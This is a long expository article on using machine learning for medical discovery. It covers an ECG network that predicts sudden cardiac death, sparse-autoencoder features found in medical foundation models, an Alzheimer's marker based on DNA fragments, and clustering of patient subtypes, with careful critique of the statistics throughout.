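The referee also asked why the network predicted dangerous rhythms better in the United States than in Sweden, where its AUC for them was 0.74. The team answered that American patients vary more in risk, which makes them easier to rank. The predicted risks varied more than four times as much in the American data, which directly supports this explanation. The team also said that American hospitals have a financial incentive to record these rhythms, which is plausible, but they could not find enough Swedish monitoring records to test it.

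The team originally flagged the 1.8% of patients with the highest predicted risk in every country. A second referee objected that a hospital can't do this unless it already knows how its patients' risks are distributed, so the team switched to a fixed cut-off of 4% predicted risk. This still flagged 1.8% of ECGs in Sweden, but it flagged 22.6% in the American data. About 11% of the American group had a dangerous rhythm recorded within a year, so the cut-off did find people at risk, but few health systems could investigate nearly a quarter of everyone who has an ECG.

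A network might also predict sudden death by recognising people who are very ill. To check this, the team tested whether the network predicted a placebo outcome, deaths that did not result from a dangerous rhythm and that a defibrillator could not have prevented. If the network detected only general frailty, it should predict both kinds of death about equally well. Its AUC for the placebo deaths was 0.585 (confidence interval 0.545 to 0.662), significantly lower than for the deaths linked to dangerous rhythms.

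This is one of the best checks in the study, because it separates two explanations that a high AUC alone cannot separate. The interval lies above 0.5, so the network probably detects a little general illness as well. The result is less informative about the effects of treatment. Drugs for dangerous rhythms can change the shape of an ECG, and the people who take them are at particular risk of the deaths that the network predicts.

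The second referee noticed that recorded rhythm disturbances made up a smaller share of all the bad outcomes in the Swedish patients with the highest predicted risk. The network might therefore be picking out more deaths that no defibrillator could prevent. The team replied that some patients die before anyone can record the rhythm. In their simulation, reducing testing by about 10% in the riskiest tenth of patients was enough to produce the same pattern. Missing records could therefore explain the pattern, but the simulation doesn't prove that they do, and the team agreed to mention both possibilities.

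Among the high-risk patients in the published study, those with a defibrillator died suddenly 54.4% less often than expected, according to Dockrill. Doctors had chosen who received a device, so the comparison is not a trial. The second referee of the earlier version found it odd that, in part of the analysis, defibrillators seemed to be associated with more sudden deaths but fewer deaths overall. The team replied that doctors give the devices to patients they expect to die suddenly, which makes the devices look harmful for that outcome. They also said that the same method, applied to patients with a low ejection fraction, gave a result close to that of randomised trials. This supports the method, though doctors may choose differently among patients whom only the network has flagged.

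Sumeet Chugh, a cardiac arrest specialist at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to select people for defibrillators. Obermeyer also advises against implanting a device based on the score, and suggests using it to decide who should have further tests.

### The slurred wave in lead aVL

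Obermeyer's team trained a generator to produce heartbeats so they could find out what the network had detected. Notes for the podcast Code & Cure describe the generator as a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the input from that list. The generator started from a real low-risk patient's ECG and changed the trace step by step until the predictor classed it as high risk.

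Many of the changes were already familiar to cardiologists, but one was new. It appeared in aVL, one of the twelve leads of a standard ECG, each of which shows the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. In the high-risk heartbeats, the aVL tracing fell from the peak of the QRS complex in a gradual slur instead of dropping sharply. Patient Care Online (2026) places the slurring in the last part of the R wave, the upward peak of the complex. The second referee described the same change as a missing S wave, the small dip that normally follows that peak.

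The team then measured the slurring in real patients. They used the first difference, which is the change in voltage from one moment to the next, and the second difference, which is the change in that change. For example, a trace that falls through 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0 has first differences of −0.5, while a slower fall through 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 gives −0.2. Anyone can calculate these numbers from an ordinary digital ECG without the network, whose weights the team did not release, citing uncertainty about European privacy law.

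The first referee was surprised that one lead mattered so much, and asked how well the network would do with each lead alone. The team trained twelve new networks, one per lead, and also measured the slurring in every lead. The results, some of which appear here, changed the team's view of the finding.

| Lead | AUC of the slurring measures (first, second difference) | AUC of a network using this lead alone | Sudden deaths within a year among that network's top 1.8% |
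|---|---|---|---|
| aVL | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| III | 0.61, 0.63 | 0.78 | 2.1% |
| V5 | 0.59, 0.62 | 0.82 | 4.7% |
| V3 | 0.50, 0.52 | 0.82 | 4.1% |
| aVR | 0.49, 0.55 | 0.82 | 3.8% |
| All twelve | – | 0.84 | 6.1% |

The slurring is easiest for people to see in aVL, but the signal is present in most leads. Measured slurring predicted sudden death slightly better in lead III than in aVL, and a network could use almost any single lead. Combining all twelve leads mainly helped identify the patients at the very highest risk.

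The visible feature also accounts for only a small part of what the network detects. Alone, it has an AUC of about 0.58 to 0.60, against 0.84 for the full network. By the bell-curve formula used for the retinal risk scores, an AUC of 0.58 means that the average scores of people who die suddenly and people who do not are 0.29 standard deviations apart. An AUC of 0.84 puts them 1.41 apart, almost five times as far. In lead V3, the slurring measures do no better than chance, yet a network using that lead alone reaches an AUC of 0.82, so it must rely largely on something other than slurring.

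Obermeyer's team accepts this. They replied that the measures are meant to suggest ideas about physiology, and that they are simple stand-ins for the shape the generator drew, which is only part of the predictor's signal. Some of the remaining signal presumably consists of features cardiologists already know.

The second referee asked whether the slurring was new. A blockage in one branch of the heart's wiring, called left anterior fascicular block, can change the same part of the trace. It also tilts the heart's overall electrical direction (axis deviation). The team compared slurring with axis deviation in a regression. In lead aVL, the first-difference measure was associated with sudden death about as strongly as axis deviation was (0.10 against 0.08 on a common scale), and both remained statistically significant. The second-difference measure was not significant in that lead.

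The team also considered other known ECG signs. Doctors already use the time from the start of the QRS complex to its peak, but this was not longer in the high-risk traces, whose changes came mostly after the peak. So the evidence that the slurring adds to existing ECG measurements is fairly good. However, the controls the team lists for this regression all come from the ECG and do not include age or sex. If slurring becomes more common with age, some of its association with sudden death could simply be because older people die more often.

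Changxin Lai of Johns Hopkins University, who wrote a commentary for *Nature*, called the study an example of deep learning moving beyond prediction towards discovery. Lai was also one of the paper's referees, according to *Scientific American*.

### Scarring as a possible cause

Obermeyer's team suspects that the slurring comes from fibrosis, or scarring of the heart muscle. Healthy muscle conducts the electrical signal quickly and evenly. Small, scattered scars force the signal to travel around them, so parts of it arrive late, which could turn a sharp drop in the trace into a gradual one. Scars can also set off the rhythms that cause sudden death, so fibrosis could explain both the shape of the trace and the risk.

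The results for individual leads fit this idea, because scattered scarring could affect nearly all leads, while a scar in one place should affect some much more than others. But the team proposed a diffuse process after seeing these results, so the results are not an independent test of it.

Some of the high-risk patients had also had heart MRI scans, which showed subtle, widespread fibrosis. Doctors usually order such scans because they suspect a problem, so these patients may have had more scarring than the rest of the high-risk group. At the first referee's request, the team labelled the explanation speculative. Biopsies have not yet confirmed it. A more direct test would compare heart tissue from people with and without the slurring who are otherwise similar, especially in age.

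## Features found inside medical foundation models

Counterfactual images combine all the changes that raise one prediction. Researchers can instead split a model's representation into separate patterns before choosing an outcome to predict. They mostly do this with foundation models, because these learn from broad data and their representations carry information about many conditions.

### Splitting a representation with a sparse autoencoder

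The separate numbers in a representation need not match single patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for directions that do. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, applied one to Merlin, a foundation model for abdominal CT scans. It works roughly like this:

1. Merlin turns a scan into a list of 2,048 numbers, *x*. Merlin's own weights stay fixed throughout.
2. An encoder multiplies *x* by adjustable weights to produce 8,192 scores, one for each possible feature.
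3. The program keeps the 40 highest scores and sets the others to zero.
4. A decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds the results, which gives a reconstruction, *x̂*.
5. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction.

Instead of a fixed limit of 40, some other designs add to the loss a penalty that grows with the scores. Either way, the autoencoder has to describe each patient with few features.

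A small example shows why the autoencoder is limited to a few features per patient. Suppose a representation has two numbers, and fluid in the abdomen (ascites) moves a patient along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A patient with a lot of fluid is at (1.2, 1.6). If the autoencoder can use both original numbers, it can reconstruct this patient perfectly without learning a feature for fluid. If it can use only one feature, the better of the two original numbers gives (0, 1.6), a squared error of 1.44. A feature pointing along (0.6, 0.8) gives no error, so training will favour it. The method assumes that only a few things distinguish each patient from the average. It also can't separate two findings that always occur together, since one direction describes both.

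Autoencoders of this kind tend to learn very specific features and miss broader ones. Holland and colleagues therefore used a nested version, which reconstructs the representation separately from the first 128 features, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 8,192. The loss is the average of the four reconstruction errors.

Holland and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on CT scans, on radiologists' written reports, and on blood tests and other laboratory measurements. The scans produced 343 features, the reports 3,315 and the laboratory measurements 627, for a total of 4,285. Oddly, the reports yielded almost ten times as many features as the scans they describe. The researchers take this as a reason to build image models that capture finer detail.

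A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's representation accurately without finding meaningful features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 909,873 CT and MRI images, using an untrained model with random weights as a control. The autoencoders reconstructed the control's representation with an R² of up to 0.915, close to the 0.941 for the best trained model. But the control's features identified anatomy with an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65, while the full representation of its trained version reached 0.91.

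### How a feature gets a name, and how the name can be wrong

Researchers name a feature by looking for what the cases that activate it most strongly have in common. Holland and colleagues automated this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google. For each feature, they took 20 patients from the top quarter of those who activated it and 20 who activated it barely or not at all. Gemini read these patients' reports or laboratory results and wrote one sentence on what distinguished the first group.

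The language model then had to sort 40 other patients, again 20 of each kind in random order, using the sentence alone. The sentence passed if the model sorted at least 75% of them correctly. Among features linked to later disease, the sentence passed for 88.6% of those from reports but only 52.5% of those from CT scans.

A name can pass this test and still be wrong, because the test only shows that the named condition tends to occur with the feature, not that the feature responds to it. Suppose a CT feature responds to the shape of a scarred (cirrhotic) liver, and the language model names it "ascites". If 80% of the patients whose scans activate the feature have ascites, against 10% of the others, sorting by ascites will be right 85% of the time. Cirrhosis often causes ascites, so this kind of mistake is likely.

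Some features have no single meaning. The instructions allowed the language model to join alternatives with "or", and it named one laboratory feature "hypocalcaemia or neutrophilia", meaning low calcium or too many of one type of white blood cell. Holland and colleagues cannot tell whether such mixtures come from the foundation model, the autoencoder or patients who often have both conditions. The names also describe the patients with the strongest activation, although the later statistics include patients at every level.

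CT features pose a further problem because the language model was given the reports but not the scans. It could not name feature I76 (the I stands for imaging). Radiologists who looked at the scans that activated I76 most saw severely swollen bowel loops full of fluid. The feature was linked to later pneumonia and sepsis, and doctors already know that a blocked bowel can let bacteria escape. So the model could not name I76 only because radiologists had not consistently recorded the finding in their reports.

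Wesp and colleagues gave a model the images as well and asked it to pick each feature's true description from five options. It chose correctly for 83 of 100 features from one foundation model and 70 of 100 from another. Guessing would give 20. But these were the features that scored best for coherence, and the scans showed normal anatomy. Recognising a slice through the chest is much easier than naming an unfamiliar sign of disease. *MedSAE* (2025) applied the method to chest X-rays and named one feature "Right upper lobe consolidation with possible cavitation", with an accuracy of 0.77. The paper concludes that medical experts still need to check such names.

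### Linking 4,285 features to later disease

*Glyph* is the largest attempt so far to use these features for medical discovery. It covers 41,628 patients who had an abdominal CT scan. Holland and colleagues trained the autoencoders and searched for associations in 14,652 patients from Stanford's main hospital, then checked the results in three other groups.

The outcomes were diagnoses that first appeared in a patient's record one to four years after the scan. The team grouped 16,553 ICD codes into broader conditions, chose the 150 that the foundation models predicted best, and removed nine that were not clear diseases. They tested each of the 4,285 features against each of the 141 remaining outcomes, for a total of 604,185 tests. Chance alone would produce about 30,000 P-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the team divided 0.05 by the number of tests and accepted only P-values below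 0.0000000828.

This left 4,463 associations between higher activation and higher risk. They involved 397 features, and about half came from the CT scans. The team then repeated the tests with the features unchanged.

| Group of patients | Patients | Associations that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Other patients at the same Stanford hospital | 3,667 | 3,095 of 4,463 (69.3%) |
| A community hospital | 17,224 | 3,314 of 4,463 (74.3%) |
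| Four Mayo Clinic hospitals | 6,085 | 1,701 of 3,109 (54.7%) |

The Mayo Clinic figure omits the laboratory features because fewer than a third of patients there had laboratory results on record. These rates are high for a search without a guiding hypothesis, and chance cannot explain them. They are probably somewhat inflated, though, because the analysis treated every scan as independent. The Mayo Clinic patients had more than two scans each on average, so treating the scans this way makes the P-values too small.

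The choice of comparison patients is a bigger concern. Patients counted as free of a disease only if they had at least four years of follow-up, but patients who developed the disease did not need that much. For coma, this left 87 cases and 2,600 comparison scans at the community hospital, and excluded 23,116 scans. Few of the excluded patients can have had an earlier coma, so most must have had too little follow-up. If follow-up ends at death, as it usually does, all the comparison patients survived for at least four years. Any sign of serious illness would then appear to predict almost every disease.

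### Adjusting for other explanations

Ascites can seem to predict liver cancer because cirrhosis causes both. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have cirrhosis. Of these, 400 have ascites and 10% develop cancer. Of the 9,000 without cirrhosis, 200 have ascites and 1% develop cancer. Within each group, the cancer rate is the same with or without ascites. Yet in the combined data, 7% of patients with ascites develop cancer (42 of 600), compared with 1.6% of those without it (148 of 9,400).

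Holland and colleagues adjusted for such confounders with a method called double machine learning. It assumes that

log-odds of the disease = *θT* + *r(W)*

where *T* is the activation of the feature, *W* is the set of confounders, *r* is any function of them, and *θ* is the effect that remains. One program estimates *r*, the risk that the confounders alone account for. Another predicts the feature from the confounders and subtracts this prediction, which leaves the part of the feature that they do not explain. The method then finds the *θ* for which this leftover part is unrelated to the remaining errors in predicting the disease. In the example, once the programs know who has cirrhosis, ascites has nothing left to explain and *θ* is zero. Each program makes predictions only for scans it did not train on, which limits overfitting.

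The confounders were age, sex, BMI, alcohol use, smoking and race, plus up to ten other features strongly linked to the same outcome. After adjustment, 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) remained significant at Stanford, and 20.7% remained significant at the Mayo Clinic.

The automatic choice of confounders can leave out the one that matters most. The team excluded any confounder whose correlation with the feature was 0.35 or more, to avoid adjusting the feature for a near-copy of itself or for its own consequences. This rule excluded liver disease, which had a correlation of 0.46 with spleen size, and an enlarged spleen remained linked to later liver cancer in all four groups after automatic adjustment. The association weakened when the team adjusted for cirrhosis and other liver findings by hand.

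### Feature I87

One CT feature, I87, predicted 96 of the 141 outcomes, more than any other feature, and these included outcomes in all 11 disease groups. Of these associations, 91 replicated in the other Stanford patients, 93 at the community hospital and 73 at the Mayo Clinic. Holland and colleagues call I87 an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern", meaning that it is related to the liver and bile ducts in a way nobody has identified.

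| Feature | Outcomes linked before adjustment | Outcomes linked after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| I87, unknown pattern | 96 | 52 (54%) |
| Low blood-cell counts | 89 | 45 (51%) |
| Blocked bile flow | 87 | 49 (56%) |
| High blood urea | 76 | 28 (37%) |
| Ascites | 68 | 14 (21%) |
| Enlarged spleen | 48 | 30 (63%) |

Before adjustment, the ascites feature looked at least as impressive as I87, with odds ratios of up to 3.17 per standard deviation of activation. Adjustment removed 54 of its 68 associations, including nine of its ten with liver disease, as expected of a marker of general illness. I87 kept just over half of its associations, including all eight with lung disease. Several ordinary findings kept a similar share, so I87 stands out for the number of its associations and its lack of an explanation.

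To look for an explanation of I87, the team covered small cubes of 15 scans and measured how far its activation fell. It fell most when they covered the veins that drain the spleen and intestines, the spleen itself, the liver or the first part of the small bowel. I87 was most common in patients who had had their gallbladder removed, followed by those with cirrhosis, high pressure in the liver's main vein or a liver transplant. The team therefore divided patients by each of these findings, and by risk scores that combined them. I87 still predicted heart attacks within several subgroups, so these findings do not fully explain the link, though the results varied with the subgroup and the adjustment.

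Another analysis partly addresses the concern about comparison patients. It followed people until death or the end of their records rather than requiring four years of follow-up, and those with higher I87 activation still became ill sooner.

Holland and colleagues suggest that Merlin may have learned a sign of disease that medicine has not recognised. This is possible, but they do not test a more ordinary explanation. Patients usually receive an injection of dye before an abdominal CT scan, and the brightness of the veins, spleen and liver depends on how much dye has reached them. Almost all the scans came from the same phase of the injection, but the exact timing varies, and dye travels more slowly in people with weak hearts. I87 might therefore partly measure circulation, which would explain its links to many diseases without an unrecognised sign of disease. Researchers could test this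 by matching patients on dye timing and heart function.

### Comparison with diagnosis codes and published markers

A patient's existing diagnoses also predict later ones, so Holland and colleagues ran the same search with ICD-derived codes in place of the features. In the other Stanford patients, 49.1% of the associations found with the codes replicated, compared with 69.3% for *Glyph*. At the community hospital, 63.9% replicated for the codes and 74.3% for *Glyph*.

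A higher percentage of *Glyph*'s associations replicated at Stanford, but the codes produced more than three times as many associations, 15,274 in total. About 7,500 of those replicated, compared with 3,095 from *Glyph*. The codes cover a patient's whole medical history, while the features are limited to the abdomen and laboratory results.

*Glyph*'s associations were also stronger, with a median odds ratio of 1.45 against 1.33 for the codes. The comparison is not quite fair if the codes were standardised in the same way, as the method implies. For a diagnosis that 1% of patients have, one standard deviation is about 0.1, so a tenfold increase in the odds of a later disease appears as an odds ratio of only 10^0.1, or 1.26.

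The team also tested whether *Glyph* features improved prediction beyond known predictors, in a test like those for the retinal risk scores. An AI program searched 342,647 papers for known predictors of 21 outcomes and found 411 that the team could reconstruct from the records. A model with these predictors, age, sex and race had an average AUC of 0.749 in patients not used in training. Adding ten *Glyph* features per outcome raised it to 0.774.

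The gain varied a lot by disease. The AUC rose from 0.673 to 0.706 for sepsis and from 0.824 to 0.854 for one form of heart failure, but it barely changed for dementia (0.871 to 0.870) and Alzheimer's disease (0.840 to 0.842). Yet a group of CT features for hardened arteries had remained linked to dementia after adjustment for ten other risk factors, with an odds ratio of 1.41. As with the retinal scores, an association that held after adjustment did not improve the ranking of patients.

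### New features tested against old diagnoses

This evidence is partly circular. A feature such as I87 is interesting because it may not match any existing diagnosis, but *Glyph* judges it by how well it predicts ICD diagnoses. Merlin also learned from scans paired with reports and diagnosis codes, so its representation already reflects the established categories to some extent. The team then selected the outcomes that the models predicted best.

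Naming only the features that are significantly associated with a code could hide the most original ones. Before doctors recognised IgG4-related disease as one illness, a feature that detected it perfectly would have been modestly associated with each of several codes, perhaps too weakly to pass the threshold. Holland and colleagues did not try to name the 3,888 features that had no significant association with any code. Some of those may be meaningless, but others may mark real differences that no code records.

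Codes also depend on each hospital's habits. A report feature for cancer that had spread was linked to 32 outcomes at Stanford. Of these links, 26 replicated at the community hospital and none at the Mayo Clinic. Holland and colleagues think differences in coding are the likely reason, since the disease itself can hardly differ that much between hospitals. They also acknowledge that some features may detect an illness the patient already had but nobody had yet recorded.

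A feature's ability to predict later diagnoses in other hospitals is good evidence that it carries information about future illness, but poor evidence that it marks a separate disease, because a general sign of frailty would also predict many diagnosis codes. Outcomes that do not depend on ICD codes would be more informative, such as deaths, later blood tests, tissue samples or the response to a drug.

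### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Researchers can also examine the inside of a model to find which kind of signal it uses, then measure that signal directly. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026 with the biology company Prima Mente, did this for a blood test. Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente's foundation model, Pleiades, analyzes these pieces along with their methylation, the chemical tags that help switch genes on and off. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* reports that Pleiades was trained on 1.9 trillion units of human DNA data.

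Prima Mente trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease in 81 people from an Oxford study, about half of them patients. Simple tests showed that the representation encodes both methylation and the length of each fragment, but they did not show which one the classifier uses. To find out, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder and calculated how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. The researchers had expected the classifier to rely on methylation, which earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's disease.

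They then built a much simpler classifier without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were consistently useful in repeated samples of the training data. They did the same for methylation and for estimates of which cells the DNA came from, and tested the results on 25 people from another cohort.

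| Information used | AUC in 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cells of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably does better than guessing in this cohort, since its interval lies above 0.5. It is much less clear whether fragment length does better than methylation, because the two intervals overlap widely. Goodfire's claim that fragment length generalises better than earlier markers therefore rests on very few people.

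The final classifier performed close to chance on people with Parkinson's disease, with an AUC of 0.51. Goodfire says this may mean the signal is specific to Alzheimer's disease. But a classifier that had learned a quirk of how the Oxford samples were collected would also fail on another dataset, so the result does not show which explanation is right.

The main limitation, according to Goodfire, is that the method identifies what drives a model's predictions but does not show whether that is the biology of the disease or an artifact of data collection. Artifacts are a serious concern with DNA fragments because laboratory handling can change their length. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* (Markus, Contente-Cuomo et al., 2018) reports that fragment size varied significantly between seven commercial kits used to extract DNA from the same pooled plasma. In 219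 clinical samples, short fragments made up a median of 91.1% of the DNA when staff had processed the blood promptly for DNA analysis, and 82.5% in archived samples, probably because blood cells burst during storage and release long pieces of DNA. *Emerging frontiers of cell-free DNA fragmentomics*, a review, cites evidence that this contamination appears when blood stands for more than six hours in a common type of tube.

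The type of tube seems to matter less, with exceptions. Markus and colleagues found no significant difference between their collection methods in 23 volunteers. *Adapting clinical chemistry plasma as a source for liquid biopsies* found somewhat shorter fragments in tubes containing heparin, which hospitals use for routine chemistry.

To address part of this problem, Goodfire ranked each person's 354 regions against one another instead of using the measured lengths, so a kit that shortened every fragment equally would have no effect. The ranking does not help if handling affects some regions more than others. In *The effect of pre-analytical and physiological variables on cell-free DNA fragmentation*, van der Pol, Moldovan and colleagues (2021) found that tubes and processing times left fragment sizes unchanged but could alter the pattern of fragments across the genome, which is closer to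 what Goodfire's classifier measures.

Sample handling could produce a false signal only if it differed between patients and healthy people. To explain the result in the 25 people, it would have to differ in a similar way in both cohorts, so it is less likely to be the full explanation, though with so few people a coincidence is also possible. A convincing test would collect blood from patients and controls at the same clinics, with the same tubes, delays and kits. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Pleiades is already part of a clinical study at 15 British sites. Its article presents fragment patterns as a new class of Alzheimer's marker and mentions neither the 25 people nor the possibility of an artifact.

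## Patient groups found by clustering

A feature inside a model, such as I87, gives each patient a score. Clustering algorithms sort patients into groups without using diagnoses as labels. Researchers have clustered patients with cancer, depression, psychosis, diabetes, sepsis and lung failure, but only a few of the resulting groups have changed how doctors treat patients.

### How researchers make a new grouping

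Most studies go through the same steps:

1. *Choose the variables.* These may be blood tests, symptoms, brain scans or gene activity. The choice largely determines the result. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, warn that clustering brain scans may sort people by brain size, and clustering genetic data may sort them by ancestry.
2. *Reduce them.* A scan can produce thousands of measurements, so researchers combine them into a few scores.
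3. *Cluster.* K-means starts with *K* provisional centres, assigns each patient to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its patients, and repeats until nothing changes. Each round lowers the sum of ‖*x* − *μ*‖², where *x* is a patient's list of scores and *μ* is the centre of that patient's group. Hierarchical clustering starts with every patient alone and keeps merging the two most similar groups. Latent class analysis assumes that the patients come from a mixture of *K* groups and estimates each patient's probability of belonging to each.
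4. *Choose the number of groups.* One common guide is the silhouette. If a patient's average distance is *a* to others in the same group and *b* to members of the nearest other group, the silhouette is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. Distances of 2 and 5 give 0.6, and a value near 0 means the patient lies on a border.
5. *Test stability.* Researchers leave out some patients, repeat the procedure and check whether the same people still end up together.

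### Cutting one smooth cloud into types

None of these steps checks whether separate groups exist. Suppose a disease has no distinct types, and a blood test among people who have it follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. K-means with two groups will split the patients at 100. The groups will average 88 and 112, a gap of 2.6 times the standard deviation within each group. With four groups, the splits fall at about 85, 100 and 115, and group membership accounts for 88% of the variance.

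These "types" would pass many of the checks that studies report. Clustering would make the same cuts at any hospital with the same bell curve, so the groups would replicate. They would also predict outcomes. If the risk of a complication is 30% at the average score and rises by 10 percentage points per standard deviation, the two groups will have average risks of 22% and 38%. But patients who score 99 and 101 would be in different groups, even though they are much more alike than patients who score 101 and 140, who would be in the same group.

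Dinga and colleagues used a null test that guards against this mistake. A computer draws artificial patients from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same spread and correlations as the real data. It clusters them the same way, records the best silhouette score, and repeats this many times. If the artificial patients often score as well as the real ones, the real data's score is not evidence of separate groups. Passing the test does not establish that separate groups exist, because a single lopsided cloud also differs from a bell-shaped one.

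### Gene activity in breast cancer

The best-known success comes from cancer research. In *Molecular portraits of human breast tumours*, Charles Perou and colleagues (2000) measured the activity of about 8,100 genes in 65 tissue samples from 42 people. Twenty of the tumours were sampled both before and after chemotherapy. The researchers used these pairs to choose their variables, keeping 496 genes whose activity varied much more between tumours than between two samples of the same tumour. This would exclude a gene whose activity mostly reflected how a surgeon had taken the sample.

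Hierarchical clustering separated three main kinds of breast tumour. Luminal tumours resemble the cells that line the milk ducts and usually carry the oestrogen receptor. A second kind has an overactive HER2 gene, and basal-like tumours usually have neither the receptor nor the overactive gene. In 2001 Therese Sørlie and colleagues divided the luminal tumours into A and B, and patients with B tumours had worse survival. Two years later they found similar groups in data from other laboratories.

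Much of this grouping lasted because it matched biological differences that doctors could already measure and treat. Hormone-blocking drugs work against tumours that carry hormone receptors, and US regulators had approved trastuzumab, which targets HER2, in 1998. The clustering mainly added the basal-like group and the split among luminal tumours. Pathologists can now approximate the groups by staining a tumour for four proteins, so a hospital can place a new patient without clustering.

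Other parts of the scheme are less well supported. Perou's team also reported a "normal-like" group, which many researchers now attribute to healthy tissue in the samples. In 2010 Britta Weigelt and colleagues compared three published rules for assigning individual patients to groups and found consistent agreement only for basal-like tumours. Luminal A and B differ mainly in how fast the cells divide, which varies continuously, so the boundary between them is partly a matter of choice.

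### Four biotypes of depression

Psychiatrists hoped that brain scans would divide depression into subtypes, as gene activity had done for breast cancer. In *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression* (2016), Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They measured how closely activity in each pair of 258 brain regions rose and fell together, which gave more than 33,000 connections per person. They clustered 220 patients who had not improved on at least two antidepressants.

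The team reduced the data to fewer than 200 connections that correlated with symptoms. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of connections and a weighted sum of symptoms that correlate as strongly as possible. One pair of sums involved loss of pleasure and slowed movement, and another involved anxiety and insomnia. Hierarchical clustering on the two sums of connections produced four "biotypes", each with 20 to 34% of the patients.

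The biotypes also appeared in people with other diagnoses. Of 39 people with generalised anxiety disorder, none of whom met the criteria for depression, 69% matched one of the depression biotypes, compared with 10% of 41 people with schizophrenia. When 50 patients had a second scan several weeks later, 90% matched the same biotype. The table shows how many of 124 patients improved by more than 25% on a symptom scale after magnetic stimulation of the brain, a treatment for depression that has not responded to drugs.

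| Biotype | Patients treated | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 82.5% |
| 2 | 16 | 25.0% |
| 3 | 41 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 27 | 29.6% |

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But all 124 patients received the stimulation, so we can't tell from the table which patients improved because of the treatment and which would have improved anyway. The table is also consistent with improvement varying smoothly with the connection scores, as in the bell-curve example.

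### The same method on Dutch patients

Dinga and colleagues applied the procedure to 187 Dutch patients with depression, an anxiety disorder or both. At first the results looked just as good, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.97 for the two pairs of sums. The usual criteria for choosing the number of groups indicated three.

The team then shuffled the symptom scores, pairing each person's scan with someone else's symptoms, and repeated the whole procedure. Correlations this high were common in the shuffled data (*P* = 0.64 and 0.99). When the team calculated the weights on nine tenths of the patients and applied them to the rest, the average correlations fell to 0.07 and −0.07.

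The reason is that the team had 150 connections and 17 symptoms for only 187 people, or little more than one person per variable, while textbooks recommend at least ten. Even if the connections were random numbers, a weighted sum of all 150 fitted to any one symptom would be expected to account for about 81% (150/186) of its variation, a correlation of 0.90. Choosing connections that already correlate with symptoms, and weighting the symptoms too, raises the correlation further.

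The evidence for the groups was also weak. Their silhouette score, which measures how well clusters are separated, was 0.34, but artificial patients drawn from a single distribution, with no separate groups, often scored as high (*P* = 0.19). Leaving out one patient and repeating every step visibly rearranged the groups. Drysdale and colleagues had tested stability only after choosing the connections and calculating the weights, which hides this kind of instability.

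The Dutch study was not a direct replication, because its patients were less ill, 30% were not depressed when they were scanned, and the team used a different symptom questionnaire. Its results show that the method can produce convincing groups from noise, but not that Drysdale's groups were noise. Drysdale and colleagues had some evidence that their groups were real. They used scans alone to assign biotypes to patients left out of the clustering, and those patients had similar symptom profiles. That suggests a real link between brain connections and symptoms, though such a link could exist without four separate types.

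Dinga and colleagues also argue that even if such a link were real, the biotypes would be a poor way to use it. A patient just inside biotype 1 would have a predicted response to stimulation of about 80%, while a nearly identical patient just across the border would have one of about 20%. Predicting from the two scores directly avoids that jump.

### Depression biotypes since 2019

Studies that use brain scans to group patients with depression have so far differed even in the number of groups they find. Tokuda, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of depression subtypes and relevant brain regions using a data-driven approach*, found three groups among 67 patients. HMP Global Learning Network, a trade publication, describes a study of 1,148 patients that found two. If depression had a few natural types that brain scans could find, different studies should converge on them.

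*Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* (Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the most careful attempt so far, found six patient groups. The team scanned 801 patients, 95% of whom were not taking antidepressants. They chose 41 measures in advance, based on theories about six brain circuits, rather than using thousands of connections. They took some measures while patients rested and others during tasks such as looking at sad faces, and expressed each as a distance from the average of healthy people.

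The six groups passed the null test (*P* = 0.016). In the same patients, three sets of measures from earlier biotype studies failed it, as did the resting measures on their own. However, with 801 patients, even a slight departure from a bell curve can be statistically significant. The average silhouette was only 0.065, meaning that a typical patient was roughly 6 or 7% closer to their own group than to the next one. Silhouettes tend to be low when there are many measures, so this figure cannot be compared with the Dutch 0.34.

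The groups were also only moderately stable. The team measured stability with an index on which 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement. The index stayed above 0.75 when they left out one patient, but was 0.35 when they left out a fifth of the patients. The smallest group had 15 people, and a different group, with 44, had no marked abnormality in any circuit.

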